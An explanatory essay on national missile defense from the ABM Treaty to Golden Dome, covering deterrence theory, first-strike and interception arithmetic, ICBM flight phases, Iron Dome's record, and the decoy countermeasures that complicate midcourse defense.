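# Missile Defense and the Pursuit of Invulnerability, from the ABM Treaty to Golden Dome

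## Nuclear retaliation and the flight of a long-range missile

Missile defense is the attempt to destroy a missile or its warhead in flight. The most demanding form is defending a whole country against intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets with a range above 5,500 km that can carry nuclear warheads through space. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), the United States has spent about $400 billion in 2020 dollars on missile defense since 1957, most of it on stopping ICBMs, but no system so far has proved effective against a realistic ICBM attack.

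Engineers disagree about whether such a shield can work, and strategists have argued since the 1960s about whether it would be desirable if it did. Without a shield, nuclear states protect themselves by threatening to retaliate. Strategists worry that a state with a shield could strike first with nuclear weapons, then use the shield to stop whatever its rival had left.

### Deterrence by retaliation

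A state that cannot stop a nuclear attack can still make it ruinous for the attacker by striking back. If two rivals can both do this, neither gains anything by attacking, and strategists consider both fairly safe even though each could destroy the other within hours. The nuclear forces a state relies on to threaten retaliation are called its deterrent.

For the threat to hold, enough of those forces must survive an attack aimed at them. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) illustrated this with a gunfight. In the Old West, the revolver let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die, so the man who drew first had the better chance of living. If each had been sure of surviving long enough to shoot back with a steady hand, neither would have gained by drawing first. Schelling concluded that Russia was deterred by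 America's power to destroy it after a Soviet first strike, not by its power to do so on an ordinary day. A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. The weapons that survive such an attack and can still fly make up the retaliatory force, or second-strike capability.

The size of an arsenal is therefore a poor guide to how well a country could retaliate. In Schelling's example, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that have only a 10 percent chance of surviving. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), at the Federation of American Scientists, estimate that the world's military stockpiles hold 9,745 nuclear warheads, with 3,912 of them on missiles or at bomber bases and about 2,100 ready for use at short notice. These numbers don't measure any country's retaliatory force, which depends on what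 an attacker could find and hit.

Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) argued that a handful of bombs is not enough to deter an attack. A journalist had written that even ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a country with ten thousand warheads. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters able to withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, the chance of one surviving the attack directed at it would be on the order of one in a million. He wrote that a retaliatory force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the enemy's active defenses, and destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation. A first strike destroys part of the force before it can retaliate, and a missile defense then tries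 to stop the rest.

### Silos, mobile launchers and submarines

A silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground with one missile in it. It cannot move, so a rival knows where it is, and its safety depends on how close an incoming warhead can land. Schelling worked through the arithmetic. If a state has *N* missiles, and an attacker sends *k* warheads at each, and every warhead has a probability *p* of destroying its target, then on average *N*(1 − *p*)^*k* missiles survive. Schelling set *p* at one half and asked how many warheads an attacker would need to leave only 100 survivors. Against 200 missiles the answer is 200. Against 400 missiles it is 800, and against 800 missiles it is 2,400. The attacker's bill grows faster than the defender's force, which led him to the odd-looking conclusion that a treaty ceiling on missiles might make both sides safer if it were set high. (He assumed that the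 attacker fires everything together and cannot see which shots have missed.)

Better accuracy has since changed the value of *p*. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press put the chance that one warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 percent in 1985 and about 90 percent by 2017. For a field of 200 silos, with one warhead sent at each, Schelling's formula gives 182 survivors at the 1985 rate and 20 at the 2017 rate. A second warhead at each silo reduces the 2017 figure to two. This calculation slightly overstates the attacker's success, because real failures tend to have common causes, but the fall in the number of survivors is hard to dispute.

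The United States keeps about 400 single-warhead Minuteman III missiles in 400 silos, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America* profile. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* argues that such a force makes a first strike harder, because an attacker would have to use many high-yield warheads to destroy it.

A missile on a truck has no concrete silo to protect it and relies on moving to avoid being found. Rail launchers also move, but only along the tracks. The American Physical Society group ranks their survivability between that of road launchers and fixed sites. Solid-fuel missiles are easier to move and hide than liquid-fuel ones, and crews can fire them sooner. Liquid-fuel missiles need fueling before launch and cannot stay fueled for long. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile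 missiles. Lieber and Press argue that radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have since made the search easier, though they still call it a major challenge.

Submarines are the hardest to find. The United States has 14 that carry ballistic missiles. Each holds up to 20 missiles, and each missile can carry up to eight warheads aimed at different targets, an arrangement known as MIRV. Schelling thought missile submarines were reassuring even in Soviet hands, since a rival who trusts his own submarines has less reason to shoot early. He wrote that the US Navy had to look for ways to detect them, but perhaps ought to hope that it would fail. Lieber and Press note, however, that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on deployment.

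### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Strategists use "stability" for two easily confused conditions. Crisis stability exists when neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis. Arms-race stability exists when neither side feels driven to enlarge or change its forces to keep its deterrent. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), officials use "strategic stability" in three senses, of which this pair is the narrowest.

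Crisis stability can fail even when nobody wants a war. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling examined how two rational players might start one because each fears an attack and knows that the other does too, which makes both more afraid. Vulnerable weapons make this worse. A bomber that could not survive an attack is useful only if its owner strikes first, so the owner has a motive to strike early. The rival can see this and has a motive to strike even earlier.

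Measures that improve one kind of stability may damage the other. Schelling's 800 missiles are safer in a crisis than his 200, but building them may prompt the other side to build more. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* raises a more basic objection, arguing that Schelling recommended, and the United States pursued, both stability and the use of nuclear threats to coerce, although the two aims often conflict. States do not always want a stable balance if an unstable one favors them.

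The value of a missile defense depends partly on where it is placed. Schelling found an even chance of saving Chicago from a multi-megaton bomb discouraging. But a defense that preserved a large part of the American striking force might be enough, because Moscow would still be certain of terrible retaliation. Interceptors around missile fields can therefore make a crisis more stable. A national shield must also protect cities, which is much harder.

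### From North Korea to Boston in 40 minutes

An ICBM fired from North Korea at Boston would travel about 11,000 km in about 40 minutes. The American Physical Society study divides the flight into three phases, and a defender's chances of intercepting the missile differ in each.

In the boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, the missile's engines burn and leave a bright plume. *How Golden Dome's space-based missile interceptors would work* (Scoles, 2026) describes the hoped-for sequence, in which satellites detect the launch and an interceptor hits the missile before it can release its warhead or any decoys. The missile is easy to see and still in one piece, but it is far away and burns only briefly. An interceptor fired from land, sea or air would typically have to start within about 500 km of the meeting point, fly at 5 km per second or more, and leave less than a minute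 after the first detection. Its base would need to be at least 100 km outside hostile territory to be secure. Newer missiles leave even less time. North Korea's liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burns for an estimated 289 seconds, but its solid-fuel Hwasong-18, first tested in 2023, burns for only about 170. Interceptors in orbit could pass over the launch site regardless of borders, but no country operates such a system.

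The midcourse phase begins when the last engine stops. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes at more than 7 km per second, and a defender with good radar can predict its path because there is no air to disturb it. This phase gives the defender by far the most time to intercept the warhead. The only system the United States has deployed to defend its homeland against ICBMs, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, operates in this phase, with interceptors in Alaska and California. But the lack of air also helps the attacker, because without drag, spent rocket stages, scraps of insulation and lightweight decoys all keep pace with the warhead, and the defender has to tell them apart from it.

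The terminal phase starts when the warhead reenters the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 km, and it lasts less than a minute. Air resistance strips away the light decoys, but only in the last ten seconds or so before the explosion. An interceptor must be very fast and very near the target to hit the warhead in that time, so a terminal defense can protect a city or a command post but not the next city.

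### Iron Dome and the tolerable leak

Iron Dome has shaped much of the recent debate, but Israel developed it to stop artillery shells, mortar rounds and simple rockets that fly 7 to 70 km at about 1 km per second and carry the equivalent of some 10 kg of TNT. An ICBM warhead arrives about seven times faster, from more than a hundred times farther away, with perhaps a million times the explosive power. Brookings' *An Iron Dome for America* points out that an Iron Dome battery typically engages weapons around 10 miles away, so similar coverage of the United States would take tens of thousands of batteries.

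When Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israel in April and October 2024, Israel's Arrow interceptors, which are larger than Iron Dome's, made most of the interceptions, with some help from US Navy ships. American supporters of a national shield wrongly credited Iron Dome. Fetter and Wright (2025), in *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?*, used press reports and videos to estimate that the defenses stopped 80 to 85 percent of the missiles they engaged. The American Physical Society group put the figure for April at 60 to 80 percent, after allowing for about ten missiles that may have landed too far from their targets for anyone to count. Neither government has released the data needed to determine the actual rate.

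Either rate was good enough for the purpose because a conventional warhead of this type wrecks reinforced concrete only within 10 to 20 meters, the Iranian missiles were not accurate enough to make up for that small radius, and Israelis had time to take shelter. At least 32 missiles struck the Nevatim air base in October, and it stayed open. Fetter and Wright, who are skeptical of national missile defense, accept that protection at this level can matter strategically, since heavier damage might have pushed Israel into a wider war. But during the latest war with Iran, the Cato Institute (2026) observed that Iranian missiles were straining Israel's defenses and sometimes penetrating them.

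The calculation is different for nuclear warheads because a single one can kill so many people. Fetter and Wright estimate that one Hiroshima-sized bomb detonated above Tel Aviv would kill 100,000 people and injure 200,000. If a defense stops each missile with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* missiles gets through is 1 − *q*^*n*. For ten missiles and an 85 percent defense, that is 80 percent. Fetter and Wright calculate that cutting the risk to 10 percent would take an interception rate of 99 percent against ten missiles and 99.8 percent against fifty. The formula applies only if each interception succeeds or fails independently of the others. If one type of decoy fools all the interceptors, the warheads get through together.

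Some supporters of missile defense think it can be worthwhile without being nearly perfect. The Biden administration's 2022 Missile Defense Review, as quoted in the American Physical Society study, aimed to deny an enemy the option of a small coercive strike, make the enemy doubt that an attack would succeed, and reduce the harm if deterrence failed. Strategists call this last aim damage limitation. It is a reasonable goal against a country with a few dozen missiles. It is harder to know whether a rival with hundreds would believe that the shield was meant for somebody else, and governments have been arguing about this for more than half a century.

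In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each only limited defenses against ICBMs. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a far more ambitious shield, which led to his Strategic Defense Initiative. The United States left the treaty in 2002 and built a small defense aimed mainly at North Korea. On January 27, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a defense of the country against missiles from any opponent, which his administration later renamed Golden Dome. In *Why Does America Need Golden Dome?*, Payne (2025) welcomes the order as a break with the past. He writes that no administration of either party since 1976 had deployed defenses to make the homeland less vulnerable to Russian or Chinese strategic missiles.

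## Why a shield combined with a first strike threatens a rival

A country that has no intention of attacking anyone can still alarm a rival by building a shield. The rival need not believe that the shield could stop a full attack. Its worry rests on four claims:

1. A first strike could destroy most of the rival's warheads before launch.
2. The shield could stop most of the warheads that remained.
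3. A leader who thought war was coming might prefer that outcome to waiting for the rival to fire everything.
4. The rival cannot rule any of this out, and so prepares for it.

Engineers can roughly estimate how well the first strike and the shield would work. Judging what leaders would do is much harder, because no two states with intercontinental missiles have ever fought a nuclear war.

### From 268 warheads to six

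A shield that stops few of the warheads in a full attack can stop most of those that survive a first strike. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, and the shield can engage 40 of them and stops 80 percent of those it engages. If the rival launches all 300, the shield stops 32 and 268 get through. If the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 90 percent of the rival's warheads, the rival has 30 left to launch. The shield can engage all 30, so it stops 24 and six get through.

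Strategists worry about the smaller, less coordinated retaliation that a state can launch after absorbing a first strike. The shield stops fewer warheads in this case than it would in a full attack, but the ones it stops make up most of the retaliation.

In general, if the rival has *W* warheads, a fraction *s* of them survives and launches, and the shield can engage *C* warheads and stops each with probability *q*, the average number that gets through is

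*sW* − *q* × min(*C*, *sW*)

where min(*C*, *sW*) is the smaller of the two numbers. As long as the survivors outnumber the shield's capacity, every additional survivor gets through. Below that point, only one additional survivor in five does, if the shield stops 80 percent. The table keeps that interception rate and varies the other two assumptions.

| Share of the 300 warheads surviving | Launched | Get through if the shield can engage 20 | Get through if it can engage 40 | Get through if it can engage 100 |
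|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 284 | 268 | 220 |
| 50% | 150 | 134 | 118 | 70 |
| 20% | 60 | 44 | 28 | 12 |
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| 5% | 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At 10 percent survival, enlarging the shield from 40 engagements to 100 changes nothing, because the shield could already engage every target. Halving the interception rate to 40 percent raises the number that gets through from six to 18. Doubling the survival rate to 20 percent instead raises it to 28. The result therefore depends mostly on how much of the rival's force survives, which the rival can partly control.

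Six is the average number of warheads that would get through. If the interceptions are independent, the chance that the shield stops all 30 is about one in 800.

Glaser and Fetter (2016) made this kind of calculation for an American attack on China, which then had about 20 silo missiles and 25 mobile missiles able to reach American cities. They estimated a 55 to 95 percent chance that no silo missile would survive, but thought the mobile missiles would probably survive if China dispersed them early in the crisis. If 80 percent of the mobile missiles launched successfully, 20 warheads would head for the United States. Assuming the defense fired two interceptors at each warhead and each interceptor had a 30 percent chance of success, about ten warheads would arrive. If China used decoys and attacked the tracking radars, most of the 20 would arrive. China's arsenal has grown greatly since then.

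The number of interceptors is a poor measure of a missile defense's capacity. Analysts often assume that each warhead would require four or five interceptors. At that rate, the 44 interceptors in Alaska and California could engage only about ten warheads.

### How much a first strike could destroy

The boldest estimate is in *The End of MAD?* (Lieber and Press, 2006), which used a simple model of a nuclear exchange to argue that the United States was close to being able to destroy Russia's and China's long-range nuclear weapons in a first strike. MAD is mutual assured destruction, in which each side could still destroy the other after absorbing a first strike. According to Lieber and Press, American forces had steadily improved while Russia's had decayed and China's had barely modernized. If they were right, even a poor missile shield would have had few surviving weapons to intercept after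 an American attack.

*Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a commentary on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, a website that tracks Russia's arsenal, noted that Lieber and Press meant every Russian launcher. In *Beyond MAD*, Safranchuk (2006) reported that Russian commentators found the article's logic flawed and its method questionable, and thought it irresponsible because it might harm relations with Washington. But Lieber and Press expected America's growing superiority to make the world less safe, according to Blair and Yali's (2006) summary of their argument.

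Less sweeping estimates can still alarm a rival. Glaser and Fetter (2001), in *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, cited studies finding that an attack with little warning could cut Russia's more than 6,000 deployed warheads to about 150 if its forces were at their everyday level of readiness. The Clinton administration was then planning a shield of 100 to 250 interceptors, which could matter a good deal against 150 warheads, though hardly against 6,000. Glaser and Fetter thought a surprise attack extremely unlikely, but pointed out that the United States also judged its own forces by how they would fare in one.

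The survival rate depends on what the force is doing when the attack comes. Submarines in port and mobile missiles in their garrisons are easy targets, but once the missiles disperse, an attacker has to find them. In 1991 American aircraft flew roughly 1,000 sorties over six weeks against about 30 Iraqi launchers without one confirmed kill, and Iraq fired 88 missiles. China's launchers are larger than Iraq's and travel with a convoy, and a nuclear weapon does not need to land as close as a conventional bomb. Glaser and Fetter estimated that 25 weapons might destroy China's 25 mobile missiles if the attacker found them standing still, and that 100 to 300 might be enough if they were moving along roads. Because the attacker would have to find them first, the Pentagon's 2002 Nuclear Posture Review called for better sensors coupled with automated analysis.

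Analysts disagree about who would win this contest. Glaser and Fetter expected China to win it by using decoys, tunnels and better operating habits. In a 2017 reply, Green and Long argued that in a long arms race the United States had a far better chance of limiting damage than Glaser and Fetter suggested. War on the Rocks' *Two Myths about Counterforce* argues instead that Russian and Chinese forces are and will remain survivable enough to make a first strike pointless. Much of the evidence is secret, but from what is public, destroying 90 percent of a small force caught unprepared looks plausible, while destroying that share of a large force that has already dispersed looks doubtful.

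### Why each side fears waiting

In peacetime, a leader considering a first strike is choosing between war and no war. In a severe crisis, the leader may think the rival is about to attack. Glaser and Fetter describe the choice then as either waiting and possibly suffering a first strike, or attacking and definitely suffering a retaliatory one.

The example roughly shows how a shield changes this choice. If the shield's owner strikes first, six warheads get through. If it waits and the rival fires everything, 268 get through. A leader who cared only about the number of warheads landing at home would strike first once the chance of a rival attack rose above 6/268, or just over 2 percent. Without the shield, the figures would be 30 and 300, and the threshold would be 10 percent. Real leaders care about much else, including the possibility that waiting will avoid war altogether, so the 2 percent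 figure is not literal. Strategists worry that the shield lowers the threshold, whatever its exact value.

The rival can make the same calculation. If both sides have shields and vulnerable missiles, each knows that the other could attack on a slight suspicion, and this knowledge makes each more suspicious. Schelling used the term "multiplier" effect for the way this reciprocal fear of surprise attack compounds. In his *Air Force Magazine* article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he called for forces that would not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory."

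Glaser and Fetter's 2001 article argues that this reciprocal fear arises only if both sides could protect themselves by striking first. A weaker state that cannot destroy its rival's missiles gains no safety by firing early, but it has other reasons to hurry. It might fire a few weapons to show resolve before it loses them, or let field commanders launch without an order from the capital. It might also prepare to launch on warning, which would leave it 30 minutes or less to detect an attack, decide and fire, or closer to 15 if the missiles came from submarines. All of these make an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely.

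The weaker state's safest precaution is to disperse its mobile missiles, but this too can prompt an attack. Each launcher that leaves its garrison reduces the stronger state's chance of destroying the missiles, so the stronger state may decide to attack before more of them disperse.

### Why the rival builds more

Suppose the rival in the example wants 30 warheads to get through after a first strike, as many as would have without the shield. It now needs to launch 62, because the shield will stop 32. If only 10 percent of its force survives, it must own 620 warheads, more than twice its present number. The rival therefore has a reason to build 320 more warheads to offset a shield that can stop at most 32. In a full attack, 588 would then get through instead of 268. In general, a rival that wants *R* warheads to arrive must own (*R* + *qC*)/*s*, as long as the survivors outnumber the shield's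 capacity.

The rival could respond more cheaply by raising its survival rate from 10 percent to about 21 percent, perhaps by keeping more missiles on the move. It could then launch the same 62 warheads without adding any to its arsenal. This would also make a crisis calmer, whereas several hundred new, accurate warheads might threaten the other side's silos.

The shield can also harm relations. Each country knows that its own shield is meant to save lives, but may see the other's as an attempt to gain the power to coerce. Glaser and Fetter think this can happen even if the shield does not work. Russian and Chinese leaders believe that the threat of retaliation already protects the United States, so they would suspect that a costly effort to add more protection had an aggressive purpose. Hard-liners in Russia and China would gain influence, and American officials might then take the resulting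 arms buildup as proof of hostility.

### Planning for what the shield might become

Overestimating a rival's shield wastes money, but underestimating it may leave a country without a deterrent, so planners tend to assume the worst. The side with the shield therefore tends to expect more warheads to get through than its rival does, even though both are assessing the same weapons. In the example, a cautious planner behind the shield might assume that the first strike destroys only 80 percent of the rival's force and that the shield stops only 30 percent of the warheads it engages, and so expect 48 to get through. The rival's planner might assume that the first strike destroys 95 percent and that the shield stops 80 percent, and so expect three.

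A shield can therefore do harm long before it protects anyone. According to the American Physical Society study, a defense against nuclear-armed ICBMs protects decisively only once it is nearly perfect, but it affects strategy and the arms race immediately.

Rivals also have to consider that a small shield may grow. Large radars and tracking satellites can take far longer to build than additional interceptors. Glaser and Fetter argue that a country that has built these sensors for a small shield has a head start on a large one, so a rival whose new missiles take years to deploy cannot safely wait to see whether the shield expands. Official aims can change as well. A 1999 law committed the United States to a defense against limited attacks, and in 2016 Congress removed the word "limited." *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) makes the same argument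 about the current program. Lamb and Grego, who led the American Physical Society study, see no prospect of an effective defense, but they expect rivals to react to a budget of hundreds of billions of dollars and a very ambitious goal.

Worst-case planning does not make every shield threatening. Glaser and Fetter accepted that a rival with 1,000 or more survivable warheads could be confident of overwhelming a shield built to stop ten missiles. They also favored interceptors based near North Korea that would attack missiles in their boost phase, because these could not reach missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China. Even then, they expected Moscow to worry about what the United States would build next.

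### Brennan's case for saving lives

Supporters of missile defense have a strong moral argument. Deterrence protects people by leaving them exposed to attack, and it might fail. Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, thought the world had been lucky so far. In *For the ABM*, Brennan (1969) supported Safeguard, the American missile defense plan of that year, but considered it too small. He also objected that it would defend retaliatory missiles, which threaten the other side's people, when he wanted defenses that saved lives. He proposed that both superpowers build such defenses on a massive scale instead of adding offensive weapons. He thought both had an interest in limiting the damage if war came, and that the Soviet Union's long preoccupation with defense suggested it would agree.

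The Atlas Society's *The Moral Necessity of Missile Defense*, an advocacy essay, quotes his best-known line: "We should prefer live Americans to dead Russians." It also quotes Fred Iklé's 1973 objection that deterrence of this kind rests on "the mass killing of hostages."

Few critics disputed the preference. According to Glaser and Fetter, the main Cold War argument against a national shield was that it would not work, and some of its strongest opponents said they would support one that worked. They thought the Soviet Union could restore its ability to retaliate for less than the shield would cost. Brennan doubted that the Soviet Union would want to. Glaser and Fetter reply, citing Glaser's 1990 book *Analyzing Strategic Nuclear Policy*, that in that case Americans would be safer mainly because of cooperation.

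By this formula, Brennan's proposal would make a full attack far less deadly but could leave a strong incentive to strike first. If each side cut its force to 50 warheads behind a shield that could engage 40, a full attack would put 18 warheads through instead of 268. But if a first strike destroyed 90 percent of the other side's force, only one warhead would get through in retaliation. If 80 percent of the missiles survived the first strike, eight warheads would get through, and attacking early would gain much less. The arrangement would be stable only with well-protected retaliatory missiles, which Brennan considered the wrong thing to defend.

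### Limiting the damage if deterrence fails

Damage limitation can be valuable even if it gives a leader no reason to start a war. In the late 1960s Defense Secretary Clark Clifford told President Johnson that the Soviet Union would lose its deterrent if a first strike and missile defenses together cut American deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. Glaser and Fetter think he was probably wrong, because they cannot see what a president would do at the risk of 10 to 40 million lives but not 120 million. But if a war happened anyway, that reduction would save at least 80 million lives.

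A second argument, from Global Security Review, is that an American promise to risk nuclear war for another country is easier to believe if the United States would suffer less in that war. Glaser and Fetter accept this logic but give it little weight in East Asia, where they think American and allied conventional forces could deter a large Chinese attack. Green and Long consider damage limitation vital to American strategy.

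Deciding how large a reduction is worth having takes some judgment. Glaser and Fetter set their lower threshold at ten warheads on ten cities. They estimate that ten 200-kiloton warheads on the centers of the largest American cities would effectively end economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of the country's output. By this standard, the shield in the example makes a real difference after a first strike, because it cuts the number of arriving warheads from 30 to six, below the threshold.

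A shield's benefit has to outweigh any increase in the risk of war. Whether it does depends on how the war starts. If warheads are a rough measure of deaths, a shield that cuts the number landing from 30 to six is worth having unless it makes such a war five times as likely. In a war that begins with the rival firing everything, the shield only cuts the number from 300 to 268, and a 12 percent rise in the likelihood of war would cancel the gain. If the rival has meanwhile expanded its arsenal to 620 warheads, the shielded country is worse off in that war than it would have been without the shield.

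### Accidental launches and small arsenals

A shield might also stop a missile fired by mistake or by a disobedient officer. Even an imperfect shield could save a city from a single missile. The danger of such a launch is real. In 1995 Russian radar detected a Norwegian scientific rocket, and the alert led to the first activation of President Boris Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase."

Glaser and Fetter doubted that a small shield would help much against a mistaken or unauthorized Russian launch. A Russian leader misled by a false alarm would probably order a massive strike. An officer able to launch one missile could probably launch many, and one submarine carried 48 to 200 warheads. Russia might also respond to the shield by keeping more missiles ready to fire, which would make a mistake more likely. They preferred improving Russia's warning systems and fitting missiles with devices that could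 destroy them after an accidental launch. *Keeping National Missile Defense in Perspective*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, adds that nobody knows how likely such launches are, and raises the question of whether a defense against asteroids should come first.

The case for missile defense is stronger against a state with only a few missiles. Stopping one or two could greatly reduce the damage, and the United States could outspend such a state by ten to one or more. The state's missiles could do little damage to American nuclear forces, so neither side would have to worry that the other might attack out of fear. Even so, interceptors in Alaska meant for North Korean warheads could, at least in theory, engage Chinese ones too.

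### Defending silos instead of cities

Defending missile silos lets more weapons survive a first strike, so it can undo the effect of the other side's shield. Suppose the rival surrounds its missiles with interceptors that stop 40 percent of the attacking warheads. The first strike now destroys 54 percent of the rival's force instead of 90 percent. The rival can then launch 138 warheads, of which 106 get through.

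It can be hard to tell whether a system is meant to protect silos or cities. Sentinel, Safeguard's predecessor, was meant to protect cities from a Chinese attack and part of the missile force from a Soviet one. *A Case For Missile Defense* (1969) judged that it would protect missile forces better than cities. Short-range interceptors beside remote silos are less ambiguous, because they cannot reach warheads falling on distant cities.

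### Would six warheads be enough to deter?

Perhaps none of this matters, because six nuclear warheads would still be a catastrophe, and it is hard to think of a political gain worth that. McGeorge Bundy, former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that real political leaders would see even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as the result of a catastrophic blunder, and that ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history." The American Physical Society estimates that a single warhead over a major American city could kill a million people.

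Bundy's argument convincingly rebuts the idea that a shield would tempt a leader to start a nuclear war in cold blood. It is weaker in a crisis, when a leader who believes missiles are coming anyway may compare six warheads with 268. It also requires the rival to stake its survival on a frightened opponent's judgment and on an estimate of six that could easily have been three. The United States has not accepted such a standard for itself. In 2001, by Glaser and Fetter's account, it still believed its security required about 2,000 deployed strategic warheads.

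## Stopping warheads in space, decoys and the test record

A shield that stops 80 percent of the warheads it engages has to identify objects about a meter long in space and hit them. America's Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) has hit its target in 11 of 20 intercept tests since 1999. Its critics worry more that it will pick the wrong target, because an attacker can send balloons and other decoys along with the warhead.

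### From warning to collision

The American Physical Society study describes how GMD would try to stop a North Korean missile. Infrared satellites and radars in or near Japan detect the missile within a minute of launch. When its engines stop, the missile releases the warhead and any decoys. These travel on with the spent last stage and other debris in a group that engineers call the threat cloud. Large early-warning radars track the cloud, and computers predict its path. Crews then launch one or more interceptors from Fort Greely in Alaska, which has 40, or Vandenberg in California, which has four.

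Each interceptor is a multi-stage rocket that accelerates a 1.4-meter kill vehicle to about 7.2 km per second and then releases it. The kill vehicle destroys the warhead by crashing into it. While the interceptor is in flight, two radars can examine the cloud of objects more closely. One is on a floating platform based in Hawaii. The platform has to be in the right place beforehand, and the radar's view is too narrow to follow several missiles at once. The Long-Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska can follow several, but its longer wavelength gives less detail.

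The kill vehicle also has its own infrared sensors. They detect the objects in the cloud only about a minute before impact, as points of light, and can't make out their shapes until the last few seconds. An onboard computer compares the points with stored information about how the warhead should look, adds any data radioed from the ground, and selects one. Small thrusters then steer the kill vehicle into that object's path. At a closing speed of 10 km per second, the kill vehicle crosses the length of the warhead in a ten-thousandth of a second, so it can't make a second attempt if it misses.

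### Why a balloon can pass for a warhead

The drag that would separate a light decoy from a warhead depends on the density of the air. An object slows at the rate

ρ*v*²*CA* / 2*m*

where ρ is the density of the air, *v* the object's speed, *C* a number that depends on its shape, *A* its frontal area and *m* its mass. A 1 kg balloon with the size and shape of a 500 kg warhead therefore slows 500 times as quickly, and a radar crew could soon tell them apart. Above the atmosphere ρ is practically zero, and gravity accelerates both equally, whatever they weigh, so they stay together until reentry.

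The physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, who had both worked on American nuclear weapons, took this argument to the public in *Scientific American* in March 1968. They argued that even China could get past Sentinel with decoys, chaff and nuclear explosions that blinded its radars. Sentinel's long-range interceptor, Spartan, carried a nuclear warhead, so it did not need a direct hit, but it still had to explode near the real target. Bethe repeated the point to a Senate subcommittee in 1969. According to Time's *The ABM*, he objected mainly to Spartan, but called Sentinel's components "well designed" and accepted using its short-range interceptors, which worked inside the atmosphere, to protect missile silos.

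The American Physical Society group makes much the same argument today about interceptors that do need a direct hit. It expects better engineering to fix some of GMD's reliability problems, but it considers telling warheads from decoys an unsolved problem. It does not expect the system to handle more than the simplest attacks within 15 years.

### Balloons, chaff, cold shrouds and blinded radars

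The simplest decoy is a warhead-shaped balloon of aluminized plastic. Its coating reflects radar, and a small heater can give it a warhead's temperature. An attacker can also disguise the warhead as a decoy, a tactic engineers call antisimulation, by putting it inside a balloon and releasing empty balloons of various sizes and temperatures around it. The balloon may also protect the warhead from a hit. SpaceDaily reported on plastic shrouds that would fit over a five-foot warhead and inflate to 30 feet across. An interceptor could tear through one shroud and leave the warhead intact, with more shrouds left to inflate.

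Against balloons, the defender can look for differences that the attacker failed to hide. A light balloon may wobble differently or cool faster in the Earth's shadow. In 2012 the National Academies recommended watching the cloud of objects for long periods with both infrared sensors and short-wavelength radars, and sending the results to the kill vehicle in flight. If this fails, the defender has to shoot at everything. The planned Next Generation Interceptor will carry several kill vehicles, which makes shooting at everything less hopeless but does not help find the warhead.

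Chaff is a cloud of thin metal strips whose radar echoes drown out the warhead's. It does not necessarily hide the warhead's heat, so the defender can turn to infrared sensors. A cold shroud around the warhead is meant to defeat those sensors. At a wavelength of 10 micrometers, an object at the temperature of liquid nitrogen gives off about a millionth as much radiation as one at room temperature, so a kill vehicle might detect it too late to steer into it. But radar can still track the shroud, and a camera may detect the sunlight it reflects.

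*Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000), which Garwin helped to write, examined the cold shroud, the warhead hidden among balloons, and a missile that scatters biological weapons in many small containers. It concluded that any of these would defeat the national missile defense then planned, even when fully deployed.

An attacker can also target the radars. North Korea's shorter-range missiles can reach those in Japan, and a nuclear explosion in space could blind others. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 km would create a cloud of ionized gas more than 400 km across, and early-warning radars would have difficulty tracking anything behind it. The largest device North Korea has tested had an estimated yield of 140 to 250 kilotons, so its cloud would be smaller. But Pentagon research in 1963 found that much smaller and thinner clouds caused average tracking errors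 of 4 km.

The defender's best answer is more radars, spread out and working at higher frequencies, but GMD depends on a few large radars with little backup. Signal loss in decibels falls with the square of the frequency, so a 10 GHz radar loses 1/400 as many decibels as a 0.5 GHz one. Even then, fluctuations in the echoes would make it harder to pick out the warhead.

### The trouble with building decoys

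The Nautilus Institute's *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System* reports the view of Sessler and colleagues that a country able to build an ICBM and a compact nuclear warhead could clearly build such countermeasures too. *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), disputes this with a history of states' attempts. By 1978 the United States had spent $1.9 billion, or $9.4 billion in 2024 dollars, on a program for decoys and new reentry vehicles. In tests, an early chaff dispenser for the Minuteman missile did not fully hide the warhead. Air Force engineers came to prefer adding real warheads, which cost about as much as good decoys and were more certain to work. When the Soviet Union tried inflatable decoys against its own experimental defense in 1961, the defense's chief designer recalled,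 his crew told the decoys from the missile and intercepted it.

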